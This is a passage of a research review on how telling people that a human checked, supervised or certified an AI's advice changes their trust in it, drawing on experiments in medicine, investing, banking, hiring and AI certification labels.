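Two earlier experiments had found that a doctor's involvement did not increase trust in an AI's advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people short online exchanges in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and got an answer. Everyone read the same answers, but the researchers attributed them to a human physician for one group, to AI for another, and to both for a third. In the second experiment, they told the third group that the answers came from an AI-supported chatbot and that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented them.

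In the first experiment, 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities rated the answers on seven-point scales. They rated the physician's answers as more reliable than either the AI's (*d* = 0.28) or the joint answers from AI and a physician (*d* = 0.29). Here *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, and values near 0.2 count as small. They also rated the physician's answers as more empathetic, by almost the same margins (*d* = 0.27 and 0.26). Ratings of the AI's answers and the joint answers did not differ significantly on either scale.

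The second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, had the same pattern. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice when they believed AI had played any part in it (*d* of at least 0.31).

At the end, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19% did so when they believed the answers came from a doctor alone, 18.5% when they believed they came from a chatbot, and 23% when they believed a doctor had reviewed the chatbot's answers. These differences could be due to chance. Saving a link shows curiosity more than reliance, so the result does not show whether people would have taken the advice.

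ChatGPT had drafted every answer, and a certified physician had edited it, added information and checked it for accuracy, so only the joint label was true. Telling people about the physician's review through that label did not raise their trust in the answers, while people who believed a doctor had written everything trusted the same text more.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found something similar with 100 participants. People rated accurate AI-written answers as more trustworthy when the researchers attributed them to a doctor than when they attributed them to AI or to a "doctor assisted by AI". The doctor label had no significant effect on trust in inaccurate AI answers. With only about 33 people per label, chance could easily produce an effect in one set of answers and not in the other, so this difference is weak evidence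 that the label helped people tell good advice from bad. In a companion experiment without labels, people rated the inaccurate AI answers 4.06 out of 5 for trustworthiness, about the same as real doctors' answers (3.85).

### Why a clinician helped in one study but not the other

The second British result can't be due to people overlooking the doctor in the joint label, because Reis and colleagues excluded the 137 people who could not correctly name the source at the end.

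A better explanation is that people notice a doctor's absence more when they can compare it with a doctor's presence. In the rash experiment, "clinician: yes" often appeared next to "clinician: no", whereas Reis and colleagues showed each person only one label. The results of *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Edwards, Entwisle and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. The researchers asked 1,010 patients in Europe and the United States how far they would trust documents about clinical trials, and each patient judged three ways of writing them. About 43% had "some" or "a lot" of trust in documents written by AI alone, 75% if a human reviewed the AI's work, and 86% if humans wrote them without AI.

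But participants in the Amsterdam experiment also read only one version each, and the civil servant's involvement still raised their ratings, so comparing versions cannot be essential. The results may differ because the civil servant made the decision, while the doctor in the joint label only revised what a chatbot had written.

Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*. Their German participants imagined four consultations with an eye doctor. Depending on the version, the doctor used no AI, AI that highlighted features in images of the retina, or AI that also suggested a diagnosis. In the second of two experiments, with 570 people, the researchers also varied whether the doctor gave her own assessment before looking at the AI's output.

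On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the decision was 5.17 without AI. It fell to 4.87 when the doctor looked at the AI's suggested diagnosis together with the images, but was 5.35 when she made her own assessment first. Many participants worried that a wrong suggestion would influence the doctor, and some asked for her to assess the images first before the researchers had tested that approach. Their worry is reasonable, since other research has found that people who must commit to an answer before seeing an AI's advice are less likely to accept bad advice. If it is true, telling patients that "the doctor examines the images before she sees the AI's diagnosis" is therefore more useful than telling them that "a doctor reviews every result".

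Willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed less than trust. In the first experiment, with 489 people, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust but did not significantly affect willingness. Schaffernak and colleagues point out that the imaginary results were always worrying and called for treatment. A patient who hears that her retina may be detaching has good reason to accept treatment even if she dislikes how the doctor reached the diagnosis.

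The order of work would explain why the joint label did poorly, since a doctor who revises a chatbot's answer has already seen it. It explains the rash experiment less well, because the AI gave the initial diagnosis there too. For the explanation to hold, respondents would have had to imagine that the clinician examined the rash afresh, which Bracic and colleagues left them free to do.

A label may also affect trust less when people can read the advice itself. Participants in Reis and colleagues' study could do so, while those in the rash experiment had only six facts about each visit. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults advice attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the human nurse's advice more credible. But it mattered about as much, and sometimes more, whether the advice matched common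 sense, for example by sending someone with chest pain to the emergency room. Being able to read the advice does not explain why the physician's name alone raised trust when the joint label did not.

Comparison and the doctor's role seem the most likely explanations, and both could contribute. To separate their effects, researchers would have to describe the doctor's role the same way to everyone, but show some people one label and others all the labels side by side.

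### Mentioning the doctor also means mentioning the AI

Respondents in the rash experiment knew that all the visits used AI, but many real patients don't know that theirs do. When a clinic tells these patients that a doctor checks its AI, it may also be telling them for the first time that it uses AI. They may then compare the arrangement with the ordinary doctor they thought they had.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a family doctor. Participants rated the doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 out of 5 on average when the advertisement did not mention AI, 3.62 when it mentioned AI for diagnosis, and 3.66 even when the AI was only for administration. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.16 with diagnostic AI. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications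 for Future Medical Education* describes a similar experiment by Chen and Cui with 1,762 American adults, in which trust and intention to seek care were lowest when the doctor used AI "extensively".

The same disclosure can therefore raise or lower trust, depending on what the patient believed before. In the survey by Edwards and colleagues, trust was 43% for AI alone, 75% for AI with human review, and 86% for writing done entirely by humans. Learning that humans review an AI's writing would raise trust for a patient who had assumed the AI worked alone, but lower it for one who had assumed humans did all the writing. This gives a clinic that wants to keep its patients' trust some reason not to mention AI.

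Good performance does not remove the preference for a human. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine* also cites an experiment by Longoni and colleagues that offered people a free diagnosis of their stress. 40% enrolled when told a human would make the diagnosis and 26% when told a computer would, although the stated accuracy was the same. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023), 53% of Americans chose a human doctor over an AI clinic. The odds of choosing the AI rose by about half when people heard from their own doctor that studies had proved it more accurate than specialists, even though the doctor would not be checking its diagnoses.

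### What patients want to know about oversight

Researchers have also asked patients what a clinic should tell them. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025) held online focus groups with 42 American patients about four AI tools, including a smartwatch that monitors the heart and a stethoscope that classifies murmurs. Participants wanted to know whether the FDA had approved a tool, whether their care team had reviewed its results and agreed with them, and who might share or sell their data. One participant imagined a board of medical providers and patient representatives that would set rules and monitor compliance.

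About 79% of the group thought AI software needed labels, but some feared a label would confuse people or oversimplify. Many preferred to hear about the AI from their own doctor. Most would not think less of a doctor who disagreed with the AI, and some would think more of her because disagreeing would show critical thinking. One said repeated disagreement would be worrying because it could mean something was wrong with the doctor, the AI or both.

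*Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (Phelps, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) reports similar answers from a survey of 313 patients at a public hospital system in San Francisco. 92% wanted to know when AI was part of their care, and 82% stressed oversight by clinicians. About 64% said they would trust AI recommendations given to their doctors. In free-text answers, patients most often asked for a physician's oversight and for rigorous evidence that the tools worked. Only 5% of the people invited took part, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

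Some people want a human involved even if they think the AI makes no mistakes. In the survey by Edwards and colleagues, 67% agreed that AI "always produces accurate and appropriate text and images", yet 95% thought it at least somewhat important for humans to help develop and review the documents, so at least six in ten held both views. Some may have agreed with the first statement without much thought, but others probably want a person who will take responsibility. In *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, another focus group study, all but three patients would choose a radiology practice that used AI, on condition that radiologists remained responsible for the final diagnosis.

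When a hospital tells patients how it oversees AI, they must decide whether to believe it. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,039 American adults in 2023. About 66% had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had little trust that it would make sure an AI tool did not harm them. Those with high trust in the health system in general had more than four times the odds of trusting it with AI. People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care were less trusting, but knowledge of AI was not significantly related to trust. Because the survey measured everything at one time, it cannot show that general trust causes trust in the use of AI. Still, a hospital's assurances about AI are likely to have the least effect on patients who already distrust the hospital.

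Distrust of this kind may be one reason certification by the local hospital had the smallest effect in the rash experiment. Yet Bracic and colleagues regard local testing as the way to show that a system works where the patient will use it. FDA approval establishes a basic level of performance, but the software may do worse with one clinic's camera or with the skin tones of local patients. A local test could reveal this, though patients might reasonably hesitate to rely on it when the hospital is testing software it has already bought.

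## Investment, banking and hiring advice: telling people who checked it

Investment and hiring advice often comes as a number or a yes-or-no recommendation, such as how much to put into shares or whether to interview an applicant, so researchers can measure how closely people follow it. They can also give everyone the same advice and vary only what they say about who produced or checked it. Any difference in behaviour beyond chance must then come from the description.

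### Supervised AI

*Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026) reports two experiments on AI-generated investment research. In the first, everyone read the same report, but the researchers described its source in one of four ways: a human, a "black-box" AI, a "glass-box" AI whose workings people can inspect, or an AI under human supervision. The labels had only small effects on how credible people found the report and no effect on how they invested. Readers found the human-supervised AI the least credible. In medicine, by contrast, the label for a physician using AI did no worse than the label for AI alone.

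An older study of hiring had more encouraging results for human involvement. In *Trust in hybrid human-automated decision-support*, Kares, König and colleagues (2023) asked 170 people, mostly psychology students, to imagine managing a company's hiring. Participants saw a shortlist of 12 out of 103 job applicants, which came from a human resources employee, an automated system, or the two in cooperation. A second experiment, with 154 people, used the same design for choosing which employees would get a bonus.

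When the shortlist had equal numbers of men and women, participants trusted the system less than the human, by 0.72 points on a five-point scale for hiring and 0.55 points for bonuses. They trusted the human and system working together about as much as the human alone, with a difference of no more than about 0.1 points. But they accepted the shortlists about equally often. In the hiring experiment, 65% accepted the human's shortlist, 61% the system's and 63% the joint one. For bonuses, participants accepted the system's shortlist most often, at 78%, though the difference could be due to chance.

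Participants could look at each candidate's photograph and profile, and everyone on the hiring shortlist met the requirements, so they had little reason to reject a reasonable list just because they distrusted its source. A yes-or-no answer also misses small changes, because someone who accepts a list with misgivings counts the same as someone who accepts it gladly. Some participants saw a mostly male shortlist, which lowered their trust regardless of who or what had produced it. Adding a human to the system did not noticeably change that reaction.

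Canadian regulations do not allow firms to give investors AI recommendations without human oversight, so Canadians are most likely to encounter AI advice through a human adviser who uses it. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* describes an experiment in which Canadians divided an imaginary $20,000 between equities, fixed income and cash after seeing a suggestion from a human, an AI tool, or a human using an AI tool. Participants who saw the suggestion from a human using an AI tool deviated from it 9% less than those advised by the human alone and 6% less than those advised by the AI alone, but these differences could also be due to chance.

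In any study of this kind, people can appear to follow advice when they would have made the same choice without it. In this experiment, some participants got a deliberately unsound suggestion that put 20% into cash. Many people wanted to hold about that much cash anyway, so they seemed to follow the bad advice more closely than the good advice. The commission had to run a second wave, with a group that received no suggestion, to find out what people would have chosen by themselves.

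### Weight of advice

Researchers can avoid this problem by recording people's own answers first, as the stricter tests of appropriate reliance do. *Weight of advice* is the share of the distance between the first answer and the advice that a person then covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose a manager rates an applicant's fit for a job at 40 out of 100, the AI recommends 70, and she settles on 50. She has moved 10 of the 30 points between her rating and the AI's, so her weight of advice is 0.33. A manager who stays at 40 scores 0, and one who adopts the AI's 70 scores 1. A manager who moves away from the advice, to 34, scores −0.2.

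Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, used this measure with 181 people who played a team leader filling a vacancy. Each participant rated three fictional applicants, saw a recommendation for each from TalentMatchPro, an invented system, and could then change the rating. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance, and they varied what participants learned about control over the system.

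| What participants learned | Average weight of advice | Difference from no stated check | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI made the recommendation (no stated check) | 0.06 | – | – |
| A colleague used the AI to reach the recommendation | 0.25 | +0.19 | .068 |
| The participant could set the AI's priorities | 0.30 | +0.24 | .023 |
| An experienced colleague had verified the AI's recommendations | 0.33 | +0.27 | .011 |

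A manager who started at 40 and got a recommendation of 70 would end up at about 42 if no check was mentioned and at 50 if told that a colleague had verified the recommendation. Because Zysk and colleagues made four comparisons, they required a *p*-value below .0125, and only the effect of verification met that threshold.

The averages for the group told about verification and the group told about a colleague's use of the AI differ by only 0.08, and the researchers did not test that difference. The standard errors of the comparisons in the table were all about 0.10, so a gap of 0.08 could easily be chance. The results therefore do not show that mentioning verification works better than mentioning a colleague's use.

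The groups were small, with 44 to 47 people each, and three ratings per person give only a rough measure of anyone's behaviour. Weight of advice is also unstable when the first rating is close to the advice. A participant who first rates an applicant at 68, sees a recommendation of 70 and drops to 64 scores −2, and one such score can dominate an average of three. When the first rating equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so the researchers excluded eight people. Scores in the group with no stated check had an average of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.64. A spread that wide is possible only if some people moved away from the advice, so the low average does not mean that everyone ignored it.

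Zysk and colleagues also report an overall test, *F*(3, 183) = 2.81, *p* = .041, that doesn't match their sample of 181 people. With four groups, the second number in the brackets should be the number of participants minus four, which would be 177. The reported 183 implies 187 participants. The difference barely affects the *p*-value, but it leaves some doubt about who was in the analysis.

Nobody had verified anything in this experiment, so the extra weight came entirely from the statement. Because the fictional applicants had no correct scores, the results show that people relied more on the AI but not whether the ratings got better or worse.

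### Bank customers and a banker with the final say

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which advice could be right or wrong and participants could win money. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained an AI on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, and its predictions were right for about 73% of loans outside its training data.

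Twenty-seven bankers then assessed ten loans each, saw the AI's risk ratings and made their final recommendations, which matched the AI's about 70% of the time. The bankers' judgement did not improve the advice. Their final recommendations were on average three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures imply that, across 270 recommendations, the bankers corrected roughly 36 of the AI's errors and replaced about 45 of its correct answers with wrong ones.

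In the main experiment, 130 customers at two branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans. They then received advice and decided again. At least a tenth of them, chosen by lottery, were paid according to one of their decisions. One group was told that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker who had worked with the AI. The third group also received the banker's advice but was not told about the AI.

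The banker and the AI gave identical advice on four of the loans. For these, customers' final decisions matched the advice 79% of the time when they knew a banker had been involved and 68% when they thought it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the banker's involvement raised the match rate by 15.5 percentage points. The effect was about 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones, though the effect for safer loans could have been chance.

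Customers followed the banker's advice about equally often whether or not they knew she had used AI, so they do not seem to have thought the AI's help made her advice better. In the medical experiments, by contrast, mentioning AI made a doctor's advice less persuasive.

The extra reliance benefited these customers. Seven of the ten recommendations were right, whether they came from the AI or the banker, and people who followed them more closely tended to do better. Yang and colleagues estimate that payoffs were about 45% higher with the banker. This does not mean that the average customer earned 45% more euros, because the estimate uses the logarithm of each payoff, which gives extra weight to near-total losses. The banker reduced under-reliance on fairly good advice, but the researchers warn that the same trust would have cost customers money if the advice had been poor.

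The advice differed on six loans, and the descriptions of the advisers differed too, so Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment online. They gave both groups identical advice and told them it was right in about 70% of cases. Among the 87 people they analysed, final decisions matched the advice 71% of the time with a banker and 65% without. After adjustment, the effect was 7 percentage points, which is smaller than at the bank but suggests that the earlier result did not depend on differences in the advice.

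### Reassurance or belief in a competent check

Yang and colleagues think the banker influenced people mainly by making them feel comfortable. Before participants learned who would advise them, they estimated how often each kind of adviser would be right. They expected an AI to be right about 70% of the time and a banker less often. Adjusting for their expectations of the AI and of a banker using it barely changed the result. People who had been unsure of their own decisions felt more *emotional trust* in the banker who used AI, and people with more emotional trust followed the advice more.

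This explanation accounts for only a small part of the effect. When the researchers took emotional trust into account, the banker's influence fell from 7.1 to 5.9 percentage points. They also measured *cognitive trust*, which concerns the adviser's competence and reliability, but participants' answers to those questions were not very consistent with one another. A poor scale can miss a real effect, so belief in the banker's competence may have played a larger part than the results suggest.

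*Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* supports a different explanation. Its second experiment compared five inferences people might draw from a description of the source. The belief that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it" (*perceived oversight adequacy*) accounted for most of the source's effect on credibility.

Researchers call such a belief a *mediator*, because the label changes the belief and the belief is linked to the outcome. They estimate its contribution by multiplying the sizes of these two links. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a label raises ratings of the oversight by 0.5 points, and that among people who saw the same label, each extra point in that rating is associated with 0.6 points more credibility. The belief then accounts for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points of the label's effect on credibility. If the total effect is 0.4 points, that is three-quarters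 of it.

Researchers assign the labels at random but not the beliefs, which weakens the method. A reader who finds a report convincing for some other reason may conclude that somebody competent must have checked it. The calculation would then count a result of credibility as its cause. Emotional trust has the same problem, especially because Yang and colleagues measured it after people had made their decisions. A stronger test would be to tell randomly chosen readers that a qualified analyst had spent an hour checking the figures, and the others that a trainee had spent five minutes on them.

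The two explanations may fit different situations. Participants in the online banking experiment knew that the advice was right about 70% of the time, so learning that someone competent had checked it gave them little reason to expect anything better, though the comfort of knowing about the check could still matter. Someone who reads an investment report without knowing its author's record has much more to gain from evidence of a competent check.

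Whether people believed that someone competent had checked the work could also explain why supervised AI did so badly. A human name on a report suggests that a person thought it through, while the phrase "human-supervised AI" may suggest that a machine wrote it and somebody monitored the process. The banker, by contrast, made the final decision on each loan.

### Supervised and verified

In ordinary use, "supervised" and "verified" mean different things. An analyst supervises an AI if she is responsible for watching it and can step in, even if she never opened the report a customer is reading. If she has verified the report, she has examined it and found it sound. Readers in the investment experiment seem to have cared that someone had reviewed the work before they saw it, and only "verified" conveys that directly.

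If the analyst skips a report, her employer can still truthfully call the AI supervised, but it would be lying if it called the report verified. Customers therefore have some reason to give more weight to "verified", at least where a false claim could get the company into trouble. A company that cannot afford to check every report has a reason to prefer "supervised".

The results fit this reading, since supervised AI had the lowest credibility in one study and verified AI had the highest weight of advice in another. But no experiment here compared "supervised" with "verified" with everything else the same. Zysk and colleagues' verifier was an experienced colleague, and participants may have responded to the experience as much as to the verification. The studies also differed in what they measured, which was the credibility of a report in one and how far people changed a rating in the other.

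*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the word "verified" is not enough by itself. In its experiment, 520 people in Germany imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. For most of them, the adviser was FinBot, a robo-adviser from an online bank. Some of this group were told nothing about FinBot's quality, some that the German testing organisation TÜV had certified it, and some that it had passed *formal verification*. The remaining participants had a professionally certified human adviser called Holger Müller.

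Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a particular property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases that someone tries. A proof might establish, for example, that the adviser never gives a risky portfolio to a customer who says she wants to avoid risk. That is a strong guarantee, but it covers only that property, not whether the investments will make money or whether the bank charges reasonable fees.

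| Adviser | Average trust (1–5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information on quality | 3.16 | €51,700 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,500 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,000 | €65,000 |
| Human adviser | 3.27 | €59,700 | €62,500 |

The differences in trust and amounts invested between the three versions of FinBot were small enough to be due to chance. Tausch and colleagues see the higher median investment with the verified version as a hint that proof might affect behaviour without affecting stated trust. This evidence is weak because participants tended to choose round numbers, and the verified version also had the largest share of people who invested nothing (7.5%). Participants invested more with the human than with FinBot, where the average across the three versions was about €54,100.

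The one clear effect of telling people about the proof was to make them more confident that they understood how FinBot worked and what its limits were. They rated their understanding at 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for people who were told nothing about FinBot's quality. They had read that FinBot's results were reliable but had learned little about how it chose investments, so they may have felt better informed than they were.

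Few people know what formal verification is, which may explain why it did not raise trust. The description of the proof also warned that it did not ensure appropriate standards and processes in FinBot's work, which gave careful readers a reason not to trust FinBot more. Participants also had none of their own money at stake. The proof applied to the whole system, whereas the colleague in the hiring experiment had checked the specific recommendations that participants were about to use. People may care more about a check on the advice in front of them, even though a proof can rule out errors that a colleague would miss.

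Participants responded much more strongly to results. At the end, the researchers told half of them that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Ratings of its dependability averaged 4.91 out of 7 after the gain and 3.42 after the loss, although participants had read that market conditions contributed to the outcome. Investors who judge an adviser by its returns could abandon a sound one after a bad market or stay with a poor one after a good market, whatever checks it had passed.

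### Whose adviser it is

Customers may also judge advice by the organisation that provides it. A well-known bank risks its reputation and answers to a regulator, but it may also earn more from some products than from others. The field experiment at the savings bank cannot separate these effects from the banker's influence, because every customer was in one of the bank's branches. Even those who received advice from the AI alone had reason to think their bank backed it.

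*Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice* (Jonaityte, 2026) describes an experiment designed to isolate the effect of the provider's identity. In it, 403 people from European Union countries receive the same recommended portfolio from an adviser described as either part of a bank or independent. Half also see a short disclaimer about the limits of the recommendation. Participants then use sliders to divide their money among cash, bonds and equities.

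The main measure is the total distance between the portfolio people choose and the recommended one. If the adviser recommends 20% cash, 40% bonds and 40% equities, and someone chooses 30%, 40% and 30%, the distance is 10 + 0 + 10 = 20 points. Jonaityte expected people to deviate more from the independent adviser's recommendation, reasoning that a bank's name makes advice seem more legitimate. But the February 2026 draft states that its results are simulated placeholders, and its text and tables give different figures for the same effect, so it doesn't yet provide evidence on whether the bank's name matters.

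The same design includes rules on access to human support. Some participants read that all customers can reach a human, while others read that access depends on wealth, and both groups rate how fair and legitimate the rule is. Because they read the rule only after choosing their portfolios, even real results could show only whether people think it unfair to reserve human help for the rich, not whether the promise of help makes anyone follow the advice.

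The AI's name may also matter. In Scoop's *Do Investors Trust AI For Stock Market Predictions?*, the researcher Verdickt reports that investors distrusted advice from ChatGPT, perhaps even more than advice from a generic "AI model". A familiar name can therefore reduce trust if people associate it with something other than reliable forecasts.

Webb (2026), in *AI & Delegation and Source Labelling*, registered a trial that would compare a bank's name with an AI label more directly. In the planned trial, 600 Australian adults would choose credit cards and then receive a recommendation from a "Bank Advisor", an "AI Advisor" or an unlabelled source. They could accept it or keep their own choice. The registry entry, from January 2026, contains no results.

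Webb wanted to see whether a bank's reputation protects its advice after bad news. Half the participants in the plan would first hear either that they had saved $31 on an earlier choice or that they could have saved $31. The message would depend on how well they had chosen, so those who heard bad news might also be worse at choosing cards. If they then relied more on the adviser, the reason could be the message or their lack of skill.

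Researchers in the trial would also ask participants about the adviser's ability separately from its motives. A customer may be sure that her bank can find the cheapest card but still suspect that it has recommended the card that earns the bank the most.

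## Certification labels: telling users that a system has been audited

A customer who suspects her bank's motives may trust an outside auditor more. But auditors write mostly for regulators and other experts, and few customers could use a long technical report to choose an adviser. A certification label reduces the report to a mark that anyone can recognise. If the label is accurate, someone with more access and skill than the customer has checked the system.

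It can be sensible to rely on a certification label. The seller of a good system gains little by calling it good, because the seller of a bad one can do the same. A label helps customers tell the two apart if bad systems can't get it. Customers can also save effort by using the label as a quick cue, although Tausch and colleagues note that it may prompt some people to think harder about what it covers. However, a label alone doesn't show how narrowly the system passed or whether the developer has changed it since.

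### A certified hiring system

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) tested invented labels in three experiments. In the first two, people imagined applying to a company whose AI, MyJob, would decide whether to invite them to an interview. Some saw a simple label for "trustworthy AI" and an explanation of what it meant. The second experiment added a detailed label, which also listed seven requirements proposed by a European Commission expert group.

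Participants then rated their trust in MyJob and their intention to use such systems, on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers distinguished cognitive trust from *affective trust*, which concerns the system's benevolence and integrity. For the third experiment, they used the detailed label and recruited a sample similar to the British population in gender, age and ethnicity. Half of the participants judged systems for job and university applications, and the other half judged systems that recommended music and television series.

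| Experiment | Label | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (128 people) | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| Second (232 people) | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| Second (232 people) | Detailed | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| Third (846 people) | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

The labels raised trust and intention in every experiment, but the size of the effect varied a lot. The simple label had about twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, although the system and recruitment method were the same. The third experiment is probably the best guide, because the first two relied on volunteers recruited through social media and direct messages, most of whom lived in Germany.

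None of the participants used a system, and no audit had taken place. They read that MyJob had a label for trustworthiness and then rated how trustworthy it was, so the ratings may partly show that they had understood the text. An applicant who needed the job might apply whether or not the company's software had a label.

The labels worked about equally well for job applications and music, even though participants rated the consequences as more serious for job applications. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, had found larger effects when the stakes were high. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people treat a label as a general symbol of credibility and assume that the certifier has already allowed for the risks. That assumption would be wrong if the certifier had applied the same modest standard to both kinds of system.

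### What people make of a missing label

Each participant in the third experiment judged two systems. The first group judged a system with the label and then one without it, while the second group judged two systems without it. Cognitive trust in the second system averaged 3.92 in the first group and 4.21 in the second. Intention to use that system was also lower in the first group, at 3.03 compared with 3.32. The difference in affective trust could be due to chance.

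De Almeida and colleagues conclude that seeing a certified system makes people trust an uncertified one less. But they also say that the order was random, with half of the participants judging the uncertified system first. Those participants had not yet seen the label, so the effect should have been concentrated in the other half, but order made no significant difference to the results.

The drop in trust may also depend on how people learn that a label is missing. De Almeida and colleagues stated that the second system "has not received a certification label", which few companies would volunteer. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some had a traffic-light label that graded their trustworthiness as low, intermediate or high, while others had no label and no mention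 of one. Better grades raised trust, intention to use the product and how much people thought it was worth. Participants judged products without a label about the same as those with the intermediate grade.

Pfeuffer's participants assumed that an unlabelled fridge was average, which is a problem for the theory that voluntary labels are enough. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes this theory, which economists call *unravelling*. The maker of the best product reveals its quality, so buyers assume that the remaining products are worse. The next-best maker then has a reason to reveal its quality too, and so on until only the worst makers stay silent. Each step requires buyers to treat silence as a sign of lower quality. If they assume instead that an unlabelled product is average, a maker that expects a low grade will do better without a label.

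A missing label is especially hard to interpret when the label is simply pass or fail, because it may only mean that nobody has assessed the product. Pfeuffer therefore favours labels with several levels. But makers of poor products could still avoid assessment, so the law would have to require products to show either a grade or a statement that they have none. A small developer that could not afford an audit would then lose customers even if its system was excellent.

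### Trust in the organisation behind the label

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that certification seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems. Trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

The Trustworthiness Assessment Model would predict this, because a certificate is a secondary cue and anyone who uses it has to trust its source. This also fits the finding that patients gave more weight to approval by the FDA or the Mayo Clinic than to approval by a local hospital. In their third experiment, De Almeida and colleagues gave participants several reasons to trust the issuer. The label came from a foundation that specialised in assessing AI, a panel of experts had checked the system, and the criteria came from the Commission's expert group. An unfamiliar logo on a website would give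 users none of these reasons.

Another explanation, which Tausch and colleagues attribute to Wischnewski and her co-researchers, is that a label reassures people about a system they doubt, but adds nothing past a *tipping point* where the system already seems trustworthy enough. Many people distrust software that screens job applicants, so MyJob may have had more to gain from a label than most systems. The explanation fits music recommendations less well, because the label worked there too, even though people have little to fear from them.

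Experts and users who discuss labels also worry about who issues them. One interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) wanted "something centralized" so that companies could not make up their own labels. Others feared that technical measures on a label would overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

In a study by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants understood seals for verification the least but wanted verification the most. A company could exploit this by advertising a proof of some minor property, since few customers would know how little it covered. In interviews, Scharowski and colleagues found that labels could ease people's worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about how well the system performed were harder to address.

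### After people have used the system

Someone who uses a certified system repeatedly can compare the label with the results. *Certified But Imperfect*, OwnYourAI's summary of an online experiment, covers 644 people who used an AI to identify bacterial infestation. Before they began, their trust averaged 3.53 if the system was certified and 3.19 if it was not. Their vigilance, or readiness to watch for mistakes, was slightly lower with certification (3.67 versus 3.87).

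Once people had used the system, its reliability was the strongest predictor of both trust and vigilance, and certification no longer had a direct effect on either. When the system performed badly, certification still lowered trust indirectly, because people had expected more of a certified system and were more disappointed. A developer that gets a poor system certified may therefore gain customers at first and then lose their trust more sharply than it would have without the label.

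When the system was unreliable, certification also made people more likely to follow its correct advice. OwnYourAI treats this as an improvement in appropriate reliance, but the measure it uses, relative AI reliance, does not cover whether people reject incorrect advice. A label that made people follow more of all the advice, correct or not, would produce the same result.

Encouragingly, experience can replace the label as a basis for trust, and the investors in Tausch and colleagues' study also responded much more to results than to certification. But people learn from experience only if they find out whether the system was right. An applicant whom MyJob rejects sees one decision and never learns whether a fair assessor would have invited him. A false label could therefore mislead applicants for years, whereas people who check for bacteria and get the correct answers afterwards might realise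 within an hour that the label is false.

### A market with hidden quality

Erlei and colleagues measured how people choose among AI systems of unknown quality. Economists call this a *market for lemons*, after American slang for a bad used car. If buyers cannot tell good products from lemons, they will pay only what an average product is worth. Makers of good products, who have higher costs, may then leave the market, which lowers the average quality.

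The researchers kept prices fixed and studied the buyers. They recruited 330 people and gave each of them 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned a small bonus for every correct answer and learned each time whether the answer was right. The ten systems changed after each decision, so participants could not find a good one and keep using it.

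Good systems were right about 90% of the time and lemons about 15%. (One sentence in *When Life Gives You AI* gives 15% as the lemons' error rate, which does not fit the payoffs.) All the lemons were trained on poor data, but a third of them still had a high accuracy score, like real systems that do well on a standard test and badly in use. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw the accuracy scores, a condition Erlei and colleagues call *partial disclosure*.

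A low score always meant a lemon, while a high score was ambiguous. If λ is the share of lemons in the market, the probability that a system with a high score is good is

P(good | high score) = (1 − λ) / [(1 − λ) + λ/3].

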